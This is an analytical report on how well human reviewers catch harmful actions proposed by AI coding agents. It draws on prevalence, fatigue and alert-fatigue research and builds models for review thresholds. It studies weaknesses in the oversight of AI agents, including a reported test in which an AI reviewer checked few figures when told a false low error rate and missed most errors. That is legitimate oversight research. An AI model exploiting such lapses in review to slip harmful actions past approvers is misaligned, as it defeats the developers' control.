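The rarity of each type of target also matters. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) used data from a baggage-screening game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. It found that detection fell by about the same number of percentage points with each tenfold drop in a target's frequency. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a developer who often catches an agent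 editing the wrong file could still miss a rare command that deletes a production database.

### A stricter criterion, a shorter search or a slip of the hand

People might miss rare targets because they demand stronger evidence before reporting one, because they stop looking sooner, or because they press the usual key before they can stop themselves. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) tested the last explanation in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. Twenty young adults looked for tools among other objects, and half of the participants could reverse their previous answer by pressing a key during the next display.

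The table gives the results, with d′ and k calculated from the formulas in the section on sensitivity and criterion. A higher k means people were more reluctant to report a tool.

| Displays with a tool | Tools missed, no corrections allowed | False alarms, no corrections allowed | d′ | k | Tools missed after corrections (other group) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.74 | 0.59 | 4% |
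| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.73 | 0.99 | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.74 | 1.37 | 10% |

When people could not correct their answers, their ability to tell the displays apart (d′) stayed the same, while their reluctance to report a tool (k) more than doubled. The match in d′ is partly luck, because the lowest false-alarm rate is based on only about six false alarms. A stricter criterion would produce this pattern, but so would slips that people notice just after answering, because both turn a correct "yes" into a "no" and leave few false alarms. People who could correct their answers first missed 27% of the rarest tools and then reduced this to 10%, so they must have noticed many of the missed tools just after answering.

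Fleck and Mitroff concluded that the prevalence effect disappears when people can correct their mistakes. Their experiment, with ten people in each group, was too small to support that conclusion, especially as misses still rose from 4% to 10%. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe reported in 2009 that people often missed some types of rare target even when they could correct their answers.

There is also good evidence that people stop looking sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage X-rays, reports that people answer "absent" faster when targets are rare and look at fewer objects in each image. This can also look like a stricter criterion, because someone who looks at half of the objects has fewer chances to find a real target or mistake a harmless object for one, so the hit and false-alarm rates both fall.

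*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) provides the best overall evidence, combining 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed stronger evidence before reporting one: their criterion was about 1.8 standard deviations stricter. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not reliably change. Professionals shifted their criterion about as much as novices. The direction of the shift is hard to doubt, but its true size may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

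The mammogram results fit this pattern less well. False alarms were 20% in the clinic and 27% in the later session, so d′ was 1.37 in the clinic and 1.79 in the later session. With only 50 cancers, that difference could be due to chance. An earlier laboratory study found that the base rate didn't affect radiologists' accuracy, but Evans and colleagues point out that it measured accuracy in a way that a change of criterion doesn't affect. A reanalysis of that study found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had shifted.

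So a bias toward answering "nothing here" explains most of the effect. The shares of that bias due to judgment, early stopping and slips probably depend on the task. Slips should matter most when people answer within a few seconds. Some of the bias is sensible, because reviewers should require stronger evidence before flagging an action when harm is rarer.

### Which remedies worked

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarizes a 2007 study in which Wolfe and several coauthors tried seven remedies for missed rare targets. Making people respond more slowly didn't help, and neither did having two people search together. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback after each answer, worked. People found more of the rare targets in the longer periods between bursts, when they got no feedback. They also raised more false alarms, as we would expect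 if the bursts had made them readier to say "yes" without making them better at recognizing targets.

Feedback on its own can make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in criterion when people learned the result of every answer. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that nothing was there, so people learn to expect nothing. Feedback that exaggerates people's misses has the opposite effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) used it in a simulated mammogram task, and participants became too ready to report cancer. An employer would struggle to keep deceiving its own developers in this way.

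Seeding reviews with a few known errors can measure the catch rate, but seeding has a mixed record of raising it. Airports use software that inserts fake threats into X-ray images, and CREST, a British research center on security threats, reports that short bursts of these images work as well as a more regular supply. But it warns that the images may not look real enough to make threats seem more common. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting known positive cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

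A different approach is to change the question. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, people had to pick the object most similar to a target in every display, whether or not a target was there. This greatly reduced the effect in three experiments with about 40 adults each, probably because people could no longer answer "nothing here" and stop early. A reviewer could similarly name the riskiest part of each request, but would still have to decide whether to approve it.

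### Attention is worth less when the agent is reliable

Reviewers may also read less closely when harmful actions are rare, because careful reading then prevents less loss. Suppose that reading a request more carefully raises the catch rate by 30 percentage points. In the running example, this prevents $30 of expected loss per request if 2% of actions are harmful, but only $3 if 0.2% are. If the extra reading takes five minutes at $1 a minute, it is worthwhile only in the first case.

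*Counting the Bandages* models this choice for someone checking a draft written by AI. We can apply a simplified version to approvals, leaving out false rejections and the cost of fixing an error. Suppose a reviewer needs T minutes on average to find the harmful detail if there is one, and the chance of still having missed it after t minutes is e^(−t/T). One more minute of checking is worthwhile as long as

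(p/T) × e^(−t/T) × L > 1

The left-hand side is the loss that the next minute prevents, and the right-hand side is the $1 it costs. The reviewer should stop when they are equal, which leaves a miss rate of

1 − h = T/(pL)

If T is five minutes and L is $5,000, the reviewer should check for about 15 minutes at a base rate of 2%, which catches 95% of errors. At 0.2%, the reviewer should check for about three and a half minutes, which catches 50%. At 0.1% or below, the reviewer shouldn't check at all.

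Multiplying the miss rate by p gives the share of all actions that are both harmful and approved. As long as checking is worthwhile, this share is T/L, or one in 1,000, whatever the base rate. In this model, a better agent saves the reviewer time but doesn't lower that share until it is reliable enough to run without review. The constant share depends on the assumed e^(−t/T) curve. The paper's more general result, that a reviewer who believes errors are rarer will check less or the same amount, holds for any curve.

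Reviewers may miss more harmful actions if they underestimate how often the agent takes them. If a reviewer thinks harmful actions are ten times rarer than they are, but still checks a little, ten times as many get through as would with an accurate estimate.

### Tests on recruiters and on an AI reviewer

Dell'Acqua tested a similar idea on people in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés, gave AI recommendations to a random subset of the recruiters and varied the quality of the AI. Recruiters with the better AI judged applications less accurately than those with the worse AI. According to Big Think, they also spent less time and effort on each résumé, followed the AI blindly and did not improve over time. Recruiters with the worse AI stayed more alert and got better at working with it.

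This result is stronger than a fall in the catch rate, because the recruiters' reduced effort did more harm than the better AI did good. Improving the AI won't necessarily have this effect every time. The recruiters also chose how to use advice on every résumé, whereas most reviewers of agent actions see long runs of requests that need no change.

*Counting the Bandages* tested an AI reviewer instead of human ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed 40 financial briefs written by another AI model. Each brief had nine figures, and 12 of the briefs contained an error. When the prompt gave the true error rate of 30%, the reviewer checked every figure and missed no errors. When the prompt gave a false rate of 3%, it checked an average of about two figures per brief, with none checked in 29 of the 40 briefs, and missed nine of the 12 errors.

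The model missed errors because it didn't look up the lines that would have exposed them. Whenever it did look up such a line, it corrected the error. Instructing the model to treat the stated error rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the rate unverified and then checked nothing.

The false rate of 3% was below the prompt's break-even rate of 4.5%, so the model acted sensibly on false information. This supports the theory's reasoning but is weak evidence about people, who are rarely told these costs and may get bored or form habits. The recruiter experiment is better evidence that people reduce their effort, although it doesn't show that they do it by weighing costs and benefits.

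### A tenfold improvement in the agent

Suppose a new version of an agent lowers the share of harmful actions from 2% to 0.2%, and the reviewer's catch rate falls from 70% to 40%. The table uses the running example's costs and a 5% false-rejection rate.

| Per 1,000 actions | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions proposed | 20 | 2 |
| Harmful actions the reviewer rejects | 14 | 0.8 |
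| Harmful actions approved | 6 | 1.2 |
| **Value of one review, V** | **$67.02** | **$1.00** |

With the new agent, 80% fewer harmful actions get through review. Even without review, it would run two harmful actions per 1,000, compared with six for the old agent with review. But the reviewer now prevents 0.8 harmful actions per 1,000 instead of 14, and each review is worth about a dollar.

Most of that drop in value comes from the better agent. Even if the catch rate had stayed at 70%, a review would be worth only $4.00. The reviewer's lower catch rate cuts that by three-quarters, to $1.00, and with a catch rate below 30%, reviewing would cost more than it saved. If the reviewer also took 30 seconds instead of two minutes, a review would be worth $2.50, which is still less than the $4.00 from the careful reviewer.

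A smaller improvement in the agent might not make the system safer. If the new agent had halved the base rate to 1% and the catch rate had fallen to 40%, six harmful actions per 1,000 would still get through. If the catch rate had fallen to 30%, seven would get through, and the better agent would have made things worse, as the better AI did for the recruiters.

The team can't easily detect the change in its reviewers by counting the harmful actions they reject. They reject 0.8 per 1,000 requests from the new agent and would reject 1.4 at the old catch rate, a difference that chance could hide for a long time. Using the same seeds before and after the upgrade would isolate the change in the reviewers, because the seeds would be equally difficult both times. The catch rate for the formula still has to come from seeds based on the new agent's mistakes.

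Keeping the seeds rare enough is harder with the new agent. If the team plants them in 1% of requests, reviewers see about six times as many harmful requests as usual. Planting 60 seeds at a rate of 0.2% would take 30,000 requests and still double the number of harmful requests reviewers see.

### How far the laboratory results apply to agents

The effect could be smaller when people approve commands than when they search pictures. People in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment took less than three seconds per display on average, while those in Hossain and colleagues' study of approval prompts typically took 16 to 39 seconds. Slips of the hand are less likely at the slower pace, though a developer who answers routine prompts in a second could easily make them. The request also stays on the screen until the developer answers. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same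 distinction between medical screening, where the image stays visible, and older studies of vigilance, where people watched for signals that soon disappeared.

Without feedback, the effect could reverse. When people judge single items without learning whether they were right, they sometimes widen a category as examples of it become rarer. A developer in that position might start to reject harmless commands that once seemed fine. However, Caruso and colleagues report that in more realistic searches, removing feedback usually eliminated the stricter criterion without reversing it. Developers do get some feedback, because most approved commands run without any visible problem. This feedback probably makes approval seem safer than it is, since harm may show up much later or not at all.

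In laboratory experiments, participants can see the target when it is present, but an approval prompt may not show what is wrong with an action. The prevalence effect can lower the catch rate only for harmful actions that the reviewer had some chance of recognizing from the prompt. Most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues analyzed had targets in 2% to 5% of trials, so there is also little evidence about the lower error rates that a reliable agent might have.

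Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people lose the ability to oversee a system effectively when it rarely needs them to intervene. Their argument draws mainly on research into other kinds of automation and on developers' own accounts, so it supports the same concern but doesn't measure the size of the effect. The drop in rejections during Anthropic's test is also consistent with their argument, but it has other possible explanations.

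A catch rate from a test in which half of the requests are harmful is therefore probably too high for ordinary work. As a rough illustration, suppose reviewers' criterion became stricter by as much as it did in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment when the share of targets fell from 50% to 2%, and d′ stayed the same. Reviewers using the Consent Ledger in Hossain and colleagues' study would then catch about 47% of harmful requests instead of 76%, and those using the conventional prompt would catch about 18% instead of 45%. They would also reject fewer harmless requests, about 3% with the Consent Ledger and 2% with the conventional prompt. The criterion shift for agent approvals could be much smaller or larger.

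## How workload and time pressure affect professional reviewers

Reviewers also miss errors for reasons unrelated to how rare the errors are. People who check patents, scans or prescriptions for a living work under time limits and heavy caseloads. Fatigue is a common explanation for their mistakes, but the word covers at least four conditions: less time per case, more cases per shift, long stretches of monitoring, and repeated alerts that turn out to be harmless.

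Heavy workloads and time pressure need different remedies. A break may help someone who has watched a screen for two hours, but it doesn't give more time to someone whose manager allows 30 seconds per case. The two also tend to occur together, because doubling a reviewer's cases without lengthening the working day halves the time available for each.

### Less time for each case

The best evidence on time comes from the US Patent Office, where promotion cuts the hours an examiner gets for each application. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications. The table shows the time allowed for applications about artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, and how much more often examiners in all fields granted patents than they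 had at grade GS-7. The last column separates the effect of promotion from the effect of years on the job.

| Examiner's grade | Hours per AI application | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 | Rise after allowing for experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 3.8 points | 2.6 points |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 7.7 points | 3.3 points |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 11.5 points | 4.9 points |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 14.8 points | 6.6 points |
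| GS-13, can sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | 16.8 points | 8.4 points |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 18.6 points | 10.3 points |

Patent examiners at the top grade have about half as much time per application as those at GS-7, and they grant patents 10 to 19 percentage points more often. The grant rate rises gradually over several promotions. Overall, about 68% of applications are granted.

Time pressure made these examiners more lenient partly because the law requires them to grant an application unless they can find and explain a reason to reject it. Frakes and Wasserman found that rejections for obviousness fell the most. These rejections take especially long because the examiner often has to combine several earlier publications to show that an invention was obvious.

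The extra patents also seem to have been weaker. Some inventors also applied in Europe and Japan, where patent offices spend more on each application. Patents that US examiners granted at GS-14 were 7 percentage points less likely to succeed at both offices than those they granted at GS-7.

This is fairly strong evidence that the shorter time caused the change. The study compared examiners' decisions with their own earlier ones, and supervisors assign applications more or less at random. Among examiners at GS-12 and above, grant rates jumped at each promotion and eventually declined for those who stayed at the same grade, so a gradual change in habits can't easily explain the pattern.

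The last two promotions also let examiners sign off on more of their own work, which could have made them less careful. But most of the increase came by the time they first reached GS-13, before supervision formally changed. Supervisors may still have checked promoted examiners less closely in practice.

In *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors*, Sokolovskaya, Shinde and colleagues (2015) had five radiologists each report 12 abdominal CT scans at their normal speed and 12 of similar difficulty twice as fast. The radiologists made 6 major misses in 60 scans at normal speed and 16 in 60 at the faster speed. The faster pace probably caused the extra misses, because the researchers assigned the scans at random. The size of the effect is very uncertain, with a rough 95% interval of 3 to 30 percentage points. Sokolovskaya called for a larger study at several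 hospitals.

Records of ordinary work can seem to contradict this experiment because difficult scans take longer and also cause more mistakes, which can hide any harm from hurrying. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes 27 CT reports with discrepancies that took radiologists 25.8 minutes on average, compared with 25.0 minutes for a control group. Yee's *Neuroradiology exam reading errors slow workflow, boost shift volume* reports on a study in which errors were associated with longer reading times. According to Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*, Muroff and Berlin found that many articles on the subject rely on a few radiologists reading a few scans.

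A small loss of accuracy can outweigh the time saved. In the running example, cutting a review from two minutes to one saves $1. At a base rate of 1%, the saving disappears if the catch rate falls by two percentage points. At a base rate of 0.1%, the catch rate would have to fall by 20 points.

### More cases in a shift

Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024), in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate at a Large Academic Medical Center*, analyzed 643 errors by specialists in brain and spine scans at one US hospital. On shifts with 19 scans or fewer, the hospital's checks found 1.34 errors per 1,000 scans. The rate was 1.88 on shifts with 20 to 28 scans and 2.60 on shifts with more than 28. It peaked at 3.03 on shifts with 67 to 90 scans, more than double the rate on the lightest shifts.

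The researchers recommend a limit of 19 to 26 scans per shift, but their data don't show that accuracy drops sharply in that range. Their method finds the cutoffs that best divide shifts into groups, so it would produce some even if the error rate rose smoothly. The lowest cutoff was 26 scans with two groups, 19 with three and 24 with four.

The study also can't establish that the extra scans caused the errors. Ivanovic and colleagues did not adjust for other differences between shifts. Shifts lasted from 6 to 12 hours, so some busy shifts may just have been long ones. Busy shifts may also have contained more simple scans, in which case the comparison understates the effect of volume. The hospital's checks found only a fraction of all errors.

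Radiology Business reports that trainee radiologists at one institution had nearly three times the odds of missing something on high-volume shifts. *Effect of shift schedule and volume on interpretive accuracy* used data on 2.9 million examinations from a practice that reads scans remotely. Among shifts with at least one major error, the number of errors rose with the number of scans, according to Health Imaging. But a radiologist who reads twice as many scans at the same accuracy will make twice as many errors, so a higher count is weak evidence that accuracy declined.

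Long hours and lost sleep can exhaust reviewers even when there is little work. Ivanovic and colleagues cite earlier research in which errors increased significantly when shifts lasted more than 10 hours. In an experiment described in AuntMinnie's *Night shifts take a toll on radiologist performance*, radiologists judged 20 bone X-rays less accurately after an overnight shift. But the remote-reading study found that errors did not differ significantly with the number of consecutive days worked.

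Ibanez and Toffel (2020) studied the records of thousands of food-safety inspections and found that inspectors cited fewer violations after they had spent more of the day inspecting, and when an inspection might run past their usual finishing time. The second result may have little to do with tiredness, because an inspector who wants to go home has a reason to stop looking. A developer who approves an agent's last few requests at the end of the workday may have the same motive.

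### When developers produce twice as much code

AI coding tools can greatly increase the amount of code that people have to review. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that large organizations were short of review capacity even before agents began proposing changes. A study by He et al. (2026) followed 802 developers whose output doubled, while the rates at which changes were merged (accepted into the shared code) and reverted (later undone) stayed flat.

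Those flat rates are reassuring, but they don't show that reviewers stayed as accurate. The merge rate is a kind of approval rate, so it barely depends on how many bad changes reviewers catch. The revert rate reflects only the missed errors that somebody later notices and chooses to fix by undoing the whole change.

The revert rate also depends on the quality of the code that developers submit. Suppose 2% of changes are faulty and reviewers catch half of them, so 1% of all changes are faulty and get through. If better tools reduced the faulty share to 1.25% while hurried reviewers caught only 20% of the faulty changes, the result would still be 1%, and the revert rate would stay the same even though reviewers had become much worse.

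More faulty changes can also get through review even if the rate stays the same. If a team goes from 1,000 changes a month to 2,000 and 1% are faulty after review in both cases, the number of faulty changes reaching the shared code rises from 10 a month to 20.

### Long stretches of monitoring

The belief that people can monitor something well for only about half an hour dates from the Second World War, when radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on watch. Mackworth, a psychologist, then had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two positions instead of one. They performed worse after 30 minutes. Some modern safety rules reflect this research, such as those that give airport baggage screeners a break every 20 to 30 minutes.

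*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same decline in real medical work. It used records from 46 English breast-screening centers, where 360 specialists read the mammograms of more than a million women. The specialists set their own pace and decided when to take breaks.

In one study, specialists' cancer detection did not fall significantly as they read up to 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more, which takes most of them over two hours. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. Their average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55.

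The study doesn't rule out a modest decline in detection. The estimated odds of finding a cancer fell by 0.2% for every five additional women, with a 95% interval from a 0.6% fall to a 0.08% rise. Compounded over 200 women, this is a fall of about 8%, with an interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise.

An earlier Norwegian study of 610,104 women and 148 radiologists, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues summarize, did find a small decline in cancer detection. Over the first 100 cases after a break, cancers detected per 1,000 women fell by 5%, and false alarms fell by 19%. Both studies suggest that specialists gradually demand stronger evidence before recalling a woman. In the English data, the criterion became stricter without a corresponding change in d′.

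Whether a stricter criterion is better depends on the cost of each kind of error. The Norwegian radiologists avoided about 50 false alarms for each extra cancer they missed. At the running example's costs, the same trade would save $1,000 by avoiding 50 wrong rejections and lose $5,000 by approving one more harmful action.

Breaks seem to reset the criterion in this kind of work. In the English study, the recall rate started at about 4.7% after a break of at least 20 minutes and at 5% after a break of eight hours or more. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012) had already reported higher recall rates in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten. Rested specialists were more suspicious and recalled more healthy women without clearly finding more cancers, so the higher recall rates don't show that they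 were more careful.

Breaks could matter more when people can't control how fast cases arrive. In a study of 22 baggage screeners at an international airport, those who worked for up to 60 minutes and could choose when to stop detected as many simulated threats as those who worked for 20 minutes. Detection tended to decline over time only when the images arrived quickly. Laboratory experiments have found that breaks can reduce this kind of decline, though not consistently.

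### Why the order of cases can mislead

In the best-known study of tired decision-makers, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) analyzed 1,112 rulings by judges on Israeli parole boards. The share of favorable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after a food break. Many people concluded that tired or hungry judges take the easy option and refuse parole.

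Weinshall-Margel and Shapard soon pointed out that the cases did not come in random order. The boards tried to finish the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to get parole, usually came last. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they accounted for whether prisoners had a lawyer.

Glöckner (2016) suggested that judges may also avoid starting a long case just before a break. Favorable rulings take longer, so these judges would make fewer of them at the end of a session. His simulations suggested that this could account for a large part of the decline. Fatigue may still have had some effect, but the original data can't show how much.

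The English mammogram study had a much better check on case order. For about half the women, two specialists read the same batch of mammograms in opposite orders, and both recalled fewer women as they went on. Differences between the women can't explain this decline, because one specialist's last cases were the other's first. The decline also appeared in sessions of every length, so it is unlikely to have arisen just because specialists who chose long sessions recalled fewer women.

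The same problem could easily arise with agent approvals, because an agent's requests change as its work progresses. It might start by editing files and end by deploying the result. If users reject fewer requests later in a session, they may have grown careless, or the agent may have learned from their earlier corrections. Placing the same seeded request at random points in the session would help distinguish these explanations.

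### Alerts that keep proving harmless

Medical software interrupts clinicians with warnings about drug interactions and reminders about vaccines or tests, and clinicians dismiss most of them. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analyzed more than 1.5 million alerts sent to 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York City. The typical clinician accepted about 19% of reminders and less than 1% of drug alerts.

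The researchers tested whether clinicians accept fewer alerts because they get used to them or because they are overloaded. If clinicians get used to an alert, they should accept it less often the longer it has been in use. If they are overloaded, they should accept alerts less often when they get more of them, when more of those are uninformative, or when they have more patients to see.

Clinicians were about 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. They were also about 10% less likely to accept one for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. Acceptance did not vary with the number of patients or visits. Of six new reminders, only the one for flu vaccination lost its effect after an early peak, probably because patients had been vaccinated elsewhere.

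If extra reminders cause this fall in acceptance, adding them can reduce the total number that clinicians accept. Suppose a clinician who gets three reminders per visit accepts 20% of them, or 0.60 per visit. With four reminders, the acceptance rate falls to 14%, or 0.56 per visit. With five, it falls to about 10%, or 0.49 per visit.

However, the study compared clinicians who happened to get different numbers of alerts, so other differences between them or their patients could explain part of the result. It also measured how often clinicians accepted alerts, and dismissing an alert is often correct. After overriding a drug alert once, clinicians overrode its repeats for the same patient 99.9% of the time. They may have done so out of habit, or because their first decision was sound and they had no reason to change it.

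A smaller study that Ancker and colleagues cite comes closer to measuring mistakes. Experts reviewed patients' records to identify drug-interaction warnings that clinicians had been wrong to override. The only factor associated with these wrong overrides was the number of less important alerts that appeared at the same time.

Removing uninformative alerts may therefore help, but the override rate, the usual measure, can exaggerate the benefit. After one hospital retired irrelevant drug-interaction alerts, the share that pharmacists overrode fell from 93% to 86%. As with saved rules for an agent's commands, the rate can change just because reviewers see different requests. If half of the original alerts were ones that the pharmacists always overrode, removing those would produce the whole fall even if nobody read the rest more carefully. To find out whether the pharmacists' judgment improved,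 the hospital would need to compare how many of the important alerts they accepted before and after.

Monitors that track hospital patients' vital signs have caused similar problems. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, covers 48 studies of alerts from such devices, 30 of which reported mainly negative effects. Frequent false alarms led some staff to ignore alarms or switch them off, much as some Claude Code users turn off permission prompts.

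There is also some evidence that people respond less to an alert over time. In another study that Ancker and colleagues cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. This resembles the habituation researchers found with security warnings. The six reminders in Ancker's study are too few to rule out such a decline for medical alerts in general.

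### What carries over to agent approvals

Medical alerts are probably the closest comparison to an agent's permission requests. Both are short and frequent, usually turn out to be harmless, and interrupt people who are trying to do something else. By contrast, a specialist reading mammograms has no other task, and a patent examiner has hours for each application. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a clinician explained that an alert that appeared when they opened a patient's chart was not a priority because they had opened the chart for a specific purpose. A developer waiting for an agent to fix a bug may treat a permission request the same way.

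If approval requests work like these alerts, the number of requests per task and the share that repeat earlier ones could matter more than how long the developer has been working. Reducing repeats would then be a better first step than scheduling breaks. But two requests with the same text can have different effects, as with `npm test`, so software can't treat every repeat as uninformative.

Reviewers in a hurry will probably make more false approvals than false rejections. Patent examiners can grant an application with less work than it takes to explain a rejection, and examiners with less time granted more. Clinicians can similarly dismiss an alert more quickly than they can act on it. Rejecting an agent's action also often takes more work than approving it, because the reviewer has to explain what was wrong or find another way to do the task.

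Like the English mammogram readers, reviewers in Anthropic's experiment may have come to require stronger evidence before flagging a problem, which could explain why rejections fell from 17% to 5%. The mammogram readers started from a much stronger position, though, because their screening program detected about 81% of the cancers that came to light at screening or in the following three years. They could become somewhat less suspicious and still find most cancers, whereas reviewers who catch 17% of harmful actions have little room to become more lenient.

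Approvals should be easier than the radar work behind the half-hour rule, because the request stays on the screen and the developer can choose when to look at it, unless the agent is holding up urgent work. This evidence therefore gives little support for a compulsory break every 30 minutes, especially since mammogram readers raised more false alarms after breaks.

None of these studies shows how many requests a developer can review before their approvals stop being useful. Patent examiners became more lenient with each cut in time, the cutoffs for brain and spine scans depended on the method, and mammogram readers' recall rates fell fastest in the first 40 cases. A model of reviewer fatigue for agent approvals needs a curve measured on those approvals. To estimate one, a team could randomly vary how many routine requests its developers receive each day and compare how many seeded harmful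 actions they catch.

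## Setting the threshold when the volume of reviews changes the reviewer

A team decides how busy its reviewers are when it sets the review threshold. A lower threshold sends them more actions, and if a heavier workload makes reviewers less accurate, as the evidence from patent offices and hospitals suggests, the catch rate falls. Each review is then worth less, so an action has to be riskier to justify one. That is a reason to raise the threshold again, which reduces the workload and lets the catch rate recover. Because the threshold and the catch rate affect each other, a team can't find the best threshold from a catch rate measured at only one workload.

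### A day with 1,000 actions

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions a day, and software sorts them into three groups by risk. The top group has 20 actions with a 10% chance of harm each, the middle group has 180 with a 1% chance, and the bottom group has 800 with a 0.1% chance. On average, the groups contain 2, 1.8 and 0.8 harmful actions. Suppose also that the reviewer catches 80% of harmful actions with 20 reviews a day, 55% with 200 and 15% with 1,000. Each assumed catch rate applies to every review that day. The dollar values use the running example's costs and a 5% false-rejection rate.

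| | Top group only | Top and middle groups | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews per day | 20 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Harmful actions reviewed | 2.0 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 55% | 15% |
| Harmful actions caught | 1.6 | 2.09 | 0.69 |
| **Value of review per day** | **$7,942** | **$9,854** | **$455** |

Reviewing everything is the worst of the three policies. It takes 50 times as many reviews as checking the top group alone and catches fewer than half as many harmful actions. At two minutes each, 1,000 reviews would take 33 hours. If one person rushed through them in eight hours, the reviews would cost $480 instead of $2,000, but the day's value would still be only about $1,975.

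If the reviewer also checks the middle group, they catch 0.99 of its harmful actions a day. But because they are busier, they catch only 1.1 of the top group's harmful actions instead of 1.6, a loss of 0.50, so the net gain is 0.49. If they check the bottom group as well, they catch another 0.12 a day there but 1.52 fewer in the other two groups.

The result for the bottom group depends on how far the catch rate falls. Reviewing everything would catch more harmful actions than reviewing 200 if the catch rate at 1,000 reviews were above 45%.

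Lowering the threshold also reduces the share of requests that are harmful, from 10% to 1.9% and then to 0.46%. This could lower the catch rate even if the reviewer had plenty of time. A team therefore has to measure its catch rate with both the number and the mix of requests that each threshold produces.

### Charging each review for the errors it causes

If the reviewer's accuracy is fixed, a review is worthwhile when the chance of harm exceeds (c + fB)/(hL + fB). A team that measured an 80% catch rate at 20 reviews a day would calculate a threshold of about 0.07% and send everything to the reviewer. It would expect reviewing the bottom group to add $801 a day, but adding that group to the other 200 reviews would lose $9,399 a day.

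The ordinary rule fails because it includes only a review's effect on the action being reviewed. Each added review also makes the reviewer slightly less accurate on all the others, so the rule has to subtract that loss from the added review's value.

Let S be the expected number of harmful actions already going to the reviewer, and let d be the drop in the catch rate from adding one more request. The new review is worthwhile if

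phL > (1 − p)fB + c + dSL

Here h is the catch rate after the drop. The left-hand side is the loss that the new review prevents. The right-hand side adds up the expected cost of blocking a harmless action, the review time, and the harmful actions elsewhere in the queue that the reviewer will now miss. Solving for p gives the corrected threshold:

p* = (c + fB + dSL)/(hL + fB)

The same condition applies to a whole group if we add up the costs and benefits of its reviews and let d be the total drop in the catch rate. Reviewing the middle group prevents $4,950 of losses a day and costs $538 in review time and wrongly blocked work, for an apparent gain of $4,412. But it also lowers the catch rate from 80% to 55%, which costs another $2,500 in the top group and reduces the gain to $1,912. Spread over 180 reviews, that $2,500 is about $14 per review, seven times the cost of the reviewer's time.

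With the charge included, the middle group breaks even at an average chance of harm of 0.61%, compared with 0.11% under the ordinary rule at the same catch rate. Its actual risk is 1%, so it passes. The bottom group would need a risk of about 1.7% to break even, which is higher than even the middle group's 1%.

A busier reviewer may also reject fewer harmless actions, just as the mammogram readers gave fewer false positives late in their sessions. This would offset part of the $7,600 cost of the misses that reviewing the bottom group causes in the other two groups. If the false-rejection rate fell from 5% to 1% when the reviewer took on all 1,000 actions, the saving would be about $800 a day.

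The best threshold can also fall inside a group. If the catch rate drops in a straight line between 20 and 200 reviews, the best number of reviews is about 186. Reviewing all 200 costs only about $13 a day more, so a small error near the best number adds little cost.

### Reviewers who tire as they go

In the example, the catch rate stays the same all day. But if reviewers tire as they work, each review affects the catch rate only for later reviews. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a system built on this idea. It belongs to a field called learning to defer, in which software learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a person.

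FALCON assumes that a person's accuracy, A, depends on n, the number of cases they have already decided in the session. Accuracy rises from a starting level A₀ to a peak A₁ during a warm-up of n₁ cases:

A(n) = A₀ + (A₁ − A₀)(n/n₁)²

After that, it falls along an S-shaped curve toward a floor, A₂:

A(n) = A₂ + (A₁ − A₂)/(1 + e^(s(n − n₂)))

The fall is steepest at n₂ cases, and s sets how sudden it is. In one of the paper's examples, applied to a session of 100 cases, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at about 100% after five cases, drops to 85% after about 38 cases and ends near 70%.

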